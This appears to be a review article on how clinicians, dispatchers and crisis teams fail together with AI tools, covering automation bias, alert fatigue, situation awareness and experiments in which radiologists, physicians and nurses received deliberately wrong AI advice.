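# How people and AI fail together in health care and crisis management

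## The systems, the teams and the failures in question

Hospitals, ambulance services and crisis centres use artificial intelligence (AI) to warn staff of danger, rank cases by urgency, find abnormalities in images, transcribe speech, draft documents and recommend what to do. In most of these uses a person or a team still makes the decision, so the result depends on how they use the output. A correct warning does not help if the nurse has learned to ignore warnings, and a wrong one does most of its harm when somebody acts on it. Researchers in medicine, disaster management and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and each other) examine these joint failures.

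The tools are common in US hospitals. ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health information technology, reported that 71% of hospitals in 2024 used predictive AI inside the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes, results and prescriptions. A survey covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* found that 31.5% of hospitals had AI that writes text built into this software, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Crisis authorities are at an earlier stage. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that Europe's science academies wrote for the European Commission, describes them as increasingly exploring such tools.

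### The work and what AI does in it

On a general hospital ward, a few nurses look after many patients and check their vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, breathing, temperature) at intervals. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, these signs often start to worsen about 24 hours before a patient goes to intensive care or dies, and staff sometimes miss the change. An early-warning system scores each patient as new measurements arrive and alerts staff when risk rises. Hospitals across NHS England use the NEWS2 score, which experts designed from clinical experience. It leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results.

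Models that learn from past cases can use more kinds of data. A model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may also draw on laboratory results, medication records and nursing notes. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* describes how such a model's alerts prompt staff to start antibiotics and fluids sooner, watch the patient more closely or call a senior doctor. Staff do not always have to respond. In the trial reported in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, software flagged 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions in a year as high-risk, and staff could choose whether to review the patient's treatment.

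A radiologist reads scans and writes a report on each. Image software may mark a suspicious region, act as a second reader, or move urgent scans to the top of the queue. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, adds another arrangement called propose-and-verify, in which the software drafts a clinical note or a billing code and a person corrects it and signs it off.

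In an emergency call centre, a dispatcher questions a caller who may be panicking, enters the answers in a computer, picks a category and sends a crew. AI can transcribe and interpret the caller's speech or propose a priority. The European Union's AI Act treats software that classifies emergency calls or sets dispatch priorities as high-risk, which makes it subject to requirements for documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

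The ambulance crew takes over from there. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians and divided the job into ten stages, from the dispatch call to the paperwork afterwards. On the way to the scene, crew members may look up treatment protocols for whatever the dispatcher has described. When they arrive, they check for hazards, then one typically assesses and treats the patient while the other talks to the family. At the hospital they hand over what they found and did, much of it from memory. AI is still rare in this work. Hou and colleagues list four relevant kinds: language models, predictive models that interpret vital signs or heart tracings, computer vision for images, and speech recognition.

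An emergency operations centre coordinates many agencies during a flood, wildfire or similar event. Pak and Mostafavi (2025), in *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience*, give the example of a mapping specialist who sees water rising near an electricity substation while field crews report washed-out roads and the regional centre tracks shelter space. Staff have to combine this information into a common operating picture, an account of events that all the agencies share. AI forecasts floods, identifies damaged buildings in satellite and drone images, and sorts messages from the public. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, describe the AIDR platform, in which people label a small set of tweets, a model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats as the disaster changes. Another system in their review,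 DisasterResponseGPT, drafts response plans within seconds for a human planner to check.

### Predictive models and language models

ASTP defines a predictive model as one that uses statistics and machine learning to classify people or give them a risk score. Image software similarly produces a label, a location or a probability. A large language model learns from vast amounts of text and generates new text, such as a summary, a situation report or an answer to a question.

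These systems fail in different ways. With a predictive model, someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* cites one sepsis model with a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 98%, and another with 90% and 64%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected patients that it does not flag. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 ward patients develop sepsis. The first model would catch about 5 of them and miss 15, with about 20 false alarms. The second would catch 18 and miss 2, with about 353 false alarms. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, would be about 21% for the first model and 5% for the second. Staff may wrongly assume that a patient is safe because the first model has not raised an alert, and they may stop responding to the second model because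 so many of its alerts are false.

SAPEA warns that language models can produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. These errors are written in fluent sentences, so anyone who uses a model's draft has to check it against another source.

Hou and colleagues also distinguish AI from automation, by which they mean machines that run fixed procedures without learning, such as a device that performs chest compressions. They concede that the boundary is not always clear. The distinction matters less for the human side of the problem, because a nurse who faces a fifth false alarm in one shift has the same decision to make whatever produced it. Much of what researchers know about how people respond to machine advice comes from older automation, including in aviation, and NEWS2 does not learn from data.

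### Failure in a socio-technical system

A socio-technical system consists of people, tools, tasks, rules and organisation, which researchers study together because each changes how the others work. The same sepsis alert may save a patient on a ward where a specialist nurse answers it at once, and have no effect on a ward where it joins a long list of unread messages. A failure mode is a specific way in which a system, or the people and AI within it, can fail. "Staff did not trust the tool" is too vague to be a failure mode, but a designer can test for one such as "the night nurse dismissed a true alert because the previous nine were false".

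In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) found no single term for what happens between people and AI, and found that several terms had more than one meaning. A few concepts, however, are stable enough to rely on.

Workload is the mental and practical demand of a task relative to what a person or team can give. An extra alert is much harder to handle during a resuscitation than in a quiet hour.

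Automation bias means giving an automated output too much weight against other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two types of error, which can be illustrated with prescribing software, the subject of *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a doctor drops a drug that the patient needs because the software wrongly warned of a danger. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no prompt, as when a doctor signs a dangerous prescription because no warning appeared. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because a missing alert leaves no entry in the log.

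Under-reliance is the opposite fault, ignoring or rejecting automated advice that is correct. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* summarises a 1997 analysis in which Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (over-reliance) from disuse (under-reliance). *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating clinical decision support, points out that both faults occur within the same clinical environment. Persuading staff to trust a tool more will therefore reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. Designers want calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Reliability in a particular case is hard to judge, because a model that is right nine times in ten overall may be wrong about most patients of a type that was scarce in its training data.

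### Situation awareness

Other failures concern what people know at a given moment. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs, uses the human factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness. Its three levels are perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next.

An ambulance call shows how the three levels differ. At the level of perception, a paramedic notices that the patient's vital signs are changing, but one absorbed in a procedure may miss the change or not hear the radio. At the level of comprehension, the paramedic recognises that this combination of signs points to an impending cardiac arrest. At the level of projection, the paramedic foresees that the present treatment will stop working, or that the scene will make it hard to get the patient out, and prepares for that. Each level depends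 on the one beneath it, but a person can see every reading and still misunderstand the case.

Crew members do not all need the same information. The National Academies use the term team situation awareness for the degree to which each member has the information their role requires. Shared situation awareness is narrower and covers only what several members need to know in common to coordinate. A driver does not need to know the exact drug dose, but the driver and paramedic must both know how soon they have to leave and for which hospital. Hou and colleagues consider it especially dangerous when two people perceive the same cues, understand the situation differently, and discover the mismatch only when their actions clash. Software adds another source of mismatch because it uses different inputs than people do and interprets them differently, and its display may show a conclusion without the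 reasons.

### In, on and out of the loop

Lawmakers and designers often respond to these risks by requiring that a person stay involved. SAPEA distinguishes three configurations.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve any action before it happens. Examples are a ward alert that leaves treatment to the nurse and doctor, and a draft response plan. With a human on the loop, the software acts on its own within set limits while a person supervises and can override it. A program that reorders a radiologist's queue comes close to this. With the human out of the loop, the software runs without routine oversight, though people can usually still switch it off. SAPEA interprets Article 14 of the AI Act as ruling out this last arrangement for high-risk uses, including those in emergency response.

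These labels describe formal authority, which can differ a good deal from actual control. A person who must approve every recommendation has little control if they cannot understand or question it. Where software works very fast or on very large volumes of data, the National Academies do not expect people on the loop to intervene before an error occurs. Those people can only turn the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. For crisis management, SAPEA found no evidence yet on which level of control suits which application.

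### Why the evidence is lopsided

SAPEA distinguishes emergencies from crises. An emergency is a serious and imminent situation that recurs regularly enough for professionals to prepare for it. In a crisis, people perceive a severe threat to a society's basic values or functioning and must respond under deep uncertainty. Most hospital and ambulance work is either emergency or routine work. One department reads thousands of similar X-rays, and a biopsy or what later happens to the patient often shows who was right. A crisis centre may see a major flood once in many years, and the next one will differ in terrain, agencies involved and available data.

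Some crisis outputs are easy to check, such as a forecast that a river will rise. Others lack a ground truth, meaning direct evidence of the right answer. SAPEA cites a comparison of two ways of ranking the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability, one that starts from theory and one that derives the ranking statistically. Both used the same datasets, yet many of the communes ranked most vulnerable by one method were ranked least vulnerable by the other. Researchers can identify automation bias or under-reliance only if they know whether the advice was correct, so without a ground truth they cannot count how often a planner was right to overrule it.

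Medicine also has a long tradition of randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the new treatment or tool. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) found 86 trials of AI. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), which required routine or near-routine care, included 54. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) counted 31 trials with 1,685,717 patients, though 1,553,175 of them were in a single UK trial of AI stethoscopes.

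Crisis management has almost no comparable evidence. Peralta, Msheik and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Disaster Medicine*, found 168 studies. Two reported prospective validation in the real world, two reported validation with human users, and 34 reported no validation at all. Their review excluded disaster work unrelated to health care, where trials are probably even rarer. The gap exists partly because researchers cannot schedule an earthquake or randomly assign regions to manage one without software.

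The medical evidence is also concentrated in certain areas. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 concern diagnostic interpretation, where researchers can often compare a clinician's reading with a reference answer. Of the 54 trials in the review by Ceccarelli and colleagues, 22 tested conversational or adaptive tools, many of them for patients managing a chronic illness or changing a habit. Neither set of studies shows much about how a ward team passes on a warning. Conclusions about crisis teams therefore rely on evidence from hospitals, aviation and simulation. That is reasonable for conclusions about the limits of human attention, but much less reliable for anything that depends on improvised teams or missing data.

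### The failure modes and the sources of evidence

Seven failure modes recur in research on the two fields:

- lost situation awareness, in one person or across a team;
- automation bias, with its commission and omission errors;
- under-reliance on correct advice;
- alert fatigue, a weaker or slower response to alerts after many that were false or unimportant;
- the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who monitor automation notice its failures late and take over badly;
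- added workload, when answering or checking the software costs more effort than it saves;
- deskilling, the loss of ability to do a task unaided after a machine has supported or done it.

Human factors theory gives reasons to expect these failures. Evidence that they occur comes from experiments with individual clinicians, simulations with whole teams, randomised trials in live service, records of systems in everyday use, and fieldwork, interviews and surveys. Experimenters can plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people follow it, which would be unethical with real patients. Records and fieldwork capture ordinary practice but often don't include the right answer.

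## What human factors theory predicts

Most of the theory comes from studies of operators in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a designer who considers the operator unreliable and so automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this remaining job is harder than the original one, and that automation takes away the practice a person needs to do it.

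### Bainbridge's ironies

An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching automatic control may handle the plant like a beginner when the automation fails. Something is probably wrong with the plant then too, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal. The operator also cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a recent clumsy correction.

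Knowledge fades in a similar way. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A parallel in medicine would be a radiology department where senior staff learned to read scans before image software arrived and trainees have never worked without it.

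Laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even a tireless observer would face the last difficulty. Engineers install an automatic system because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task because the person cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A nurse may doubt a high risk score for a patient who is sitting up and eating lunch, but cannot verify how the software combined 50 measurements.

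These are arguments, supported by scattered laboratory results and observations from plants. Bainbridge gave no estimate of how often takeovers go wrong.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of the argument. They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend a decision, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was working.

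The researchers considered several causes, including lapses of vigilance and changes in the feedback that operators receive, and concluded that the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who reads a recommendation can skip the work of looking up the facts and fitting them together, which they would have to do to make the decision themselves. If this is right, the out-of-the-loop problem can affect even a busy and alert doctor, who will know less about the patient after accepting a correct recommendation than after working out the answer.

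Operators need time to learn what a process is doing before they take control of it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from failed automation has no such period and has to act on very little information.

### One patient at three levels of awareness

Suppose a 70-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. Under the old routine, a nurse would have come every four hours to count her breaths, take her pulse and blood pressure, and talk to her. Now she wears a wireless sensor, and software turns its readings into a risk score on a screen at the nurses' station. Overnight she develops an infection.

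The sensor improves perception by taking readings every minute, but only of what it measures. A nurse who visits less often may not notice that the patient has cold hands or has become slightly confused. Hou and colleagues expect something similar in ambulances, where paramedics who leave monitoring to AI may become worse at noticing subtle changes. Bainbridge also described how automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a device raises the patient's oxygen supply to keep her blood oxygen steady, the reading stays normal while her lungs get worse, until the device reaches its limit.

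The score then rises from 40 to 55, which could mean infection, bleeding, pain or a loose sensor. A nurse who sees only the score cannot tell which reading changed, as a nurse who had taken the readings could. The nurse also cannot see that the patient takes a drug that slows the pulse, which may be keeping the score too low. Hou and colleagues attribute this loss of comprehension to opaque software, which leaves clinicians unable to interpret its conclusions, decide how far to trust them, or notice that its assumptions do not fit the patient.

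Projection suffers when nurses follow prompts without understanding where the patient is heading. A nurse who has followed the patient since the evening might already be asking about an intensive care bed, while one prompted to repeat the observations in an hour waits for the next prompt. Automation can also improve projection. Bainbridge cited a simulator study in which pilots reported planning less with the autopilot on in abnormal environmental conditions, but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, apparently because the autopilot freed them to think. The software could give the nurse time to think ahead about this patient, but on a short-staffed ward the nurse will probably spend that time on other patients.

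If the sensor comes loose at four in the morning, the nurse has to rebuild all three levels of situation awareness at once. The patient may still be no worse off overall, because under the old routine staff sometimes missed a decline that lasted a whole day. The theory predicts harm on nights when the software fails or the illness takes a form that the score does not capture.

### Complacency, misuse and disuse

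Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributed poor monitoring to the way people divide their attention. It found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. People attend to the tasks that will not get done without them, so they check the automated task less often and miss its failures. The review treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of this process, and found both in experts as well as novices. On this account, a doctor who stops checking a reliable tool is using limited time sensibly until the tool makes a mistake, and a reminder to stay vigilant does not give the doctor more time to check.

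Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation from disuse, and traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. In the earlier sepsis example, the more sensitive model gave about 20 false alerts for every true one. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate without regard for the effect on people's performance.

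Disuse can have causes unrelated to accuracy. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Skill gives workers status and the confidence that they can take over, and a job spent watching a machine threatens both. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review covering several professions, describes how people may also abandon an accurate system after a single visible error.

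### Routine gain and failure recovery

Researchers also study how the effects change as a machine does more of the work. A common scheme divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that highlights abnormal readings belongs to the early stages, software that recommends a drug dose to the third, and a pump that delivers the dose by itself to the fourth. Automation increases when software is used in later stages or has more authority within a stage.

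Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea that more automation improves performance and lowers workload while everything works, but makes performance drop more when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder. The idea rests on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which used rank correlations (from −1 to 1). More automation went with better routine performance (0.51), worse performance when people had to return to manual control after a breakdown (−0.34), and lower situation awareness (−0.29). The effect on workload was weak and inconsistent.

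The trade-off was steepest in the six experiments that compared software that only informs with software that selects an action. In these, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, though few of the six measured recovery. This suggests that a hospital takes on more risk by moving from a deterioration alert to a recommended treatment than by making the alert more detailed.

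Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that these results apply to skilled work. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used only students. In the other four, air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, while with more automation military personnel did worse at the routine task and airline pilots did better. Jamieson and Skraaning also reported their own early results from licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation did not change routine performance or workload, and it raised situation awareness.

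*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), by the same two researchers, then tested the effect directly with expert operators. Wickens and colleagues replied that it was not a proper test. The early results do lack a figure for the return to manual control, which is half of the trade-off. The effect is fairly well supported for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but there are too few experiments to say whether it holds for experts in complex work, a group that includes most clinicians and crisis managers.

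### Where awareness resides

All these accounts, like Endsley's definition, place awareness in a person's head. Under that definition, a team's awareness depends on whether each member knows what their role requires. Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard US Navy ships, thought it too narrow to look only inside individual heads. One sailor takes a bearing, another plots it on a chart, and the ship's position comes from combining their work. Hutchins concluded that cognition extends across people, artefacts and their surroundings, a view known as distributed cognition. The ergonomists Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon applied similar reasoning to situation awareness. In their theory, awareness belongs to the whole system, including its devices, and team members need compatible understandings of the situation more than identical ones.

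Suppose a laboratory computer holds a dangerous potassium result that nobody on the ward has opened. On Endsley's view, nobody is aware of the result. The designer should therefore find out which role needs it and put it on that person's screen, then test the design by pausing a simulation and asking staff what they know. On the distributed view, the system already holds the information, and the fault lies in its route from laboratory to ward. The designer should therefore trace that route, including the telephone call that a technician used to make before the software replaced it. Hou and colleagues cite supporting research from emergency departments, where coordination depended on physical objects and conversation as well as digital records, and new systems caused breakdowns when designers misjudged how information travelled.

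A defender of Endsley's view can reply that a chart does not understand or foresee anything. This distinction between people and tools is harder to make with AI. The National Academies committee, which adopts Endsley's definition, proposes that an AI system may need its own model of the situation, its human colleagues and its own limits, but says this does not imply consciousness.

More measurements support the individual view of situation awareness. The committee cites a meta-analysis that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. The distributed view fits what fieldworkers observe but produces fewer measurements that could disprove it. Designers can use both views. The committee recommends displays that show team members what a teammate is looking at and how that person interprets it, which supports both what each person knows and how information passes between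 them.

### The person and the machine as one unit

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who developed the idea of joint cognitive systems, argued that researchers should study the person and machine together and judge the pair by how well it keeps a situation under control. An older approach, dating from 1951, listed what people and machines each do better and assigned tasks accordingly. That works only if the tasks do not affect each other.

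Bainbridge cited a study in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. A test of the aid alone would not have found this. A person also has to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the two will have the same trouble as a human team with no clear division of responsibility. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a diagnostic model's accuracy on stored cases how well doctors will diagnose with it.

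*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) criticises standard models for assuming one person works with one machine, when many dispersed teams respond to a wildfire or a pandemic. It draws on field studies from health care, emergency management, transport control and the military, in which people stepped in and out of each other's roles as needed and followed colleagues' work while apparently absorbed in their own. An AI assistant that talks to one dispatcher through a headset may help that dispatcher but deprive colleagues at the next desk of information they used to overhear. The paper favours designing for such teams with cognitive work analysis, which maps what a work setting demands and allows.

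### Predictions that researchers can test

The mechanisms lead to predictions that an experiment or a set of records could contradict:

- After a failure, people who had been following recommendations will recover more slowly than people who had received only information.
- Clinicians who accept correct advice will remember less about the patient than clinicians who decided for themselves.
- People will miss more of a system's errors as their other tasks multiply.
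- Unaided skill will decline with prolonged use, and people who train with the tool may never acquire it.
- A more accurate tool will sometimes leave the team's results unchanged or make them worse.

Complacency theory predicts that people will follow wrong advice, and the analysis of false alarms predicts that they will ignore right advice. Both can be true, and one person could make both mistakes on the same night with two different tools, because people learn from the errors they meet. If a tool is wrong once in 200 cases and a doctor uses it ten times a shift, the doctor will meet an error about once in 20 shifts, and may have stopped checking long before then. A nurse who gets 20 false alerts for every true one will usually see several false ones first, and may have stopped responding by the time the true one comes.

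Workload is harder to fit into this theory. If attention explains complacency, people should rely on automation more when they are busy. But Bainbridge quoted an older study in which people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. A theory that can explain either result afterwards predicts neither, so researchers need to set the tool's error rate, the visibility of its errors and the workload in advance. They also need to state whether they expect people to rely on the tool too much or too little, and count both mistakes. Experiments that deliberately give clinicians wrong advice directly test whether they rely on it too much.

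### What the theory may miss about language models

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that Bainbridge's original warnings still apply and that AI adds new difficulties because it takes on cognitive tasks. People struggle to understand AI well enough to adapt to it, and its limitations are hard to see. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a set of slides on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, adds that AI can bias its users' attention and decisions, so that human errors compound its own. These points concern AI in general. Language models also differ from plant controllers in ways that may change the predictions.

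Much of the evidence on how people recover from automation failures comes from systems that stopped working, so people knew they had to take over. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously for that reason. A language model that invents a drug allergy keeps writing in the same confident style, so nothing signals that someone needs to take over, and the evidence may not apply. The half-hour limit on vigilance may not apply either, because it concerns displays on which little happens. A doctor correcting AI-drafted notes reads continuously, and the errors differ from note to note.

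Bainbridge also argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow. A language model may only seem to meet this condition. It will explain its answers in ordinary clinical language on request, but the explanations are themselves generated text and may not match the process that produced the answers. They can also be persuasive when the answers are wrong, a problem that chemical plant operators did not face with their controllers.

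Drafting tools may weaken awareness even when people make every decision. Bainbridge drew on memory research to suggest that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning, and wondered whether an operator would learn much from a display that required no thought. A nurse who signs a drafted handover note may not go back over the patient's day, as she would have to if she wrote the note herself. This loss is easy to overlook because the drafting tool would count as low-risk under the four-stage scheme, since it only summarises information.

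The older theory also assumes that a designer decides in advance which tasks go to the machine, leaving people with the unusual cases. Users of a language model make that decision with each request, and *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* describes general models as potentially useful in situations that nobody foresaw. If the models also handle unusual cases well, people will step in less often and get less practice. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

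## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

Researchers test whether clinicians follow a machine's mistakes by giving them cases with known answers, along with advice on each case that is sometimes wrong. The measured effect of the wrong advice depends on what they compare that advice with.

Suppose radiologists rate 60% of a set of scans correctly on their own, 80% with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers their accuracy by 60 percentage points compared with correct advice, but by 40 compared with no advice. The larger figure combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs the smaller figure, because the alternative is usually to go without, but several of these experiments had no unaided group.

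### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale doctors use to classify breast findings and decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which appeared to come from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. Pictures of the screen in the publisher's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), show a heatmap over each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

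When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 19.8% of the time, or on two or three of the 12 mammograms. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists. It fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, but there were only five of them.

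These differences are large, but Dratsch and colleagues did not report how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms unaided. If the inexperienced readers would have rated half of them correctly without AI, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points, not 60.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study in which Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham compared ten readers' performance with and without AI. The readers first interpreted mammograms without AI, and six weeks later they read with a commercial product that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. Of the 60 cases analyzed, the product had missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

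Of the 14 cancers the product failed to mark, the median reader found about ten alone (71% sensitivity) and five or six with the product (39%). The extra misses are omission errors, and all of them count as harm because the comparison is with unaided reading.

Eye tracking provided a partial explanation. On those cases, the readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the product (0.44 versus 0.47 times a second) and for slightly less time (0.54 versus 0.56 seconds). Such small differences can hardly account for half the lost cancers. The readers may have looked at many of the right places and decided that nothing was there when they saw no mark.

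Contrary to complacency theory, readers' specificity on the 14 cancer-free cases that the product had falsely marked rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the product. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers flagged a harmless area unaided, but only two did so when the product showed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. A low score may have reassured readers about a shadow that already worried them, in which case the advice was only partly wrong.

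Chen and colleagues concluded that manufacturers should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But the usual way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the threshold for marking, which produces more marks. Cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none, and the researchers warned against adding more marks.

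### Physicians using a chatbot

Advice from a language model comes with reasons, so a doctor can check it against the facts of the case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that tested whether doctors do this. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

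Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

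The average probably understates the loss on the three altered cases, because it also covers three on which both groups received the same kind of advice. If the whole loss fell on the altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Since every physician had taken the course, we cannot tell from the trial whether it helped, but much of the problem remained after 20 hours of training. The trial also had no group without AI, so a physician misled by a planted error may still have done better on the other three cases than without it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a small change in how physicians receive AI advice.

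### Nurses and a risk score

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran a much larger experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases under four conditions. The conditions were no AI, a percentage likelihood that the patient would soon need emergency care, AI annotations that picked out relevant readings in the patient's data, and the percentage and annotations together.

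Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. The researchers measured performance by how well the ratings separated patients who later had an emergency from those who did not. With the most accurate predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they did 96% to 120% worse.

A loss of more than 100% means that a nurse worries more, on average, about stable patients than about emergency patients. Suppose that a nurse working alone gives emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and stable patients 3, a gap of 4 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% loss closes it, so the ratings no longer show who is in danger. A 120% loss reverses it, so the nurse rates stable patients 0.8 points higher than emergency patients.

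The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own. When nurses saw its predictions for these cases, they followed them and misjudged patients they would otherwise have judged correctly. The researchers' further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was right. The researchers think the prediction changed how the nurses thought about the patient, and do not attribute the problem to laziness or a conscious decision to let the machine decide.

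Annotations, which could have sent the nurse back to the evidence, had similar but weaker effects than the percentage when shown alone, and adding them to the percentage made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which in Rayo's view overwhelmed whatever the annotations contributed. The result may be due partly to this display, and the annotations might have contributed more beside a less conspicuous prediction.

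Nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates with varying clinical training. There were only ten cases, so very few could lie at either extreme. The experiment still had far more participants than the radiology studies and, unlike the trial in Pakistan, included people working without AI. It used joint activity testing, in which researchers test people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

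### The break-even error rate

Results for correct and wrong advice invite the question of how often a tool can be wrong before it does more harm than good. Let *g* be the average gain in performance when the advice is correct, *l* the average loss when it is wrong, and *p* the share of cases in which it is wrong. The average change in performance is then

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *l*

which is zero when *p* = *g* / (*g* + *l*). With a gain of 53% and a loss of 96%, the break-even error rate is 53/149, or 35.6%. With 67% and 120%, it is 67/187, or 35.8%. On the extremes that Morey and colleagues measured, then, a tool would improve average performance as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 36% of cases.

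That figure is not a sound basis for approving a tool. It assumes that every prediction is either the best or the most misleading in the experiment, although most fall somewhere between. It also pairs the low ends of the two ranges and then the high ends, which need not go together. Pairing a gain of 53% with a loss of 120% gives 31%, and pairing a gain of 67% with a loss of 96% gives 41%.

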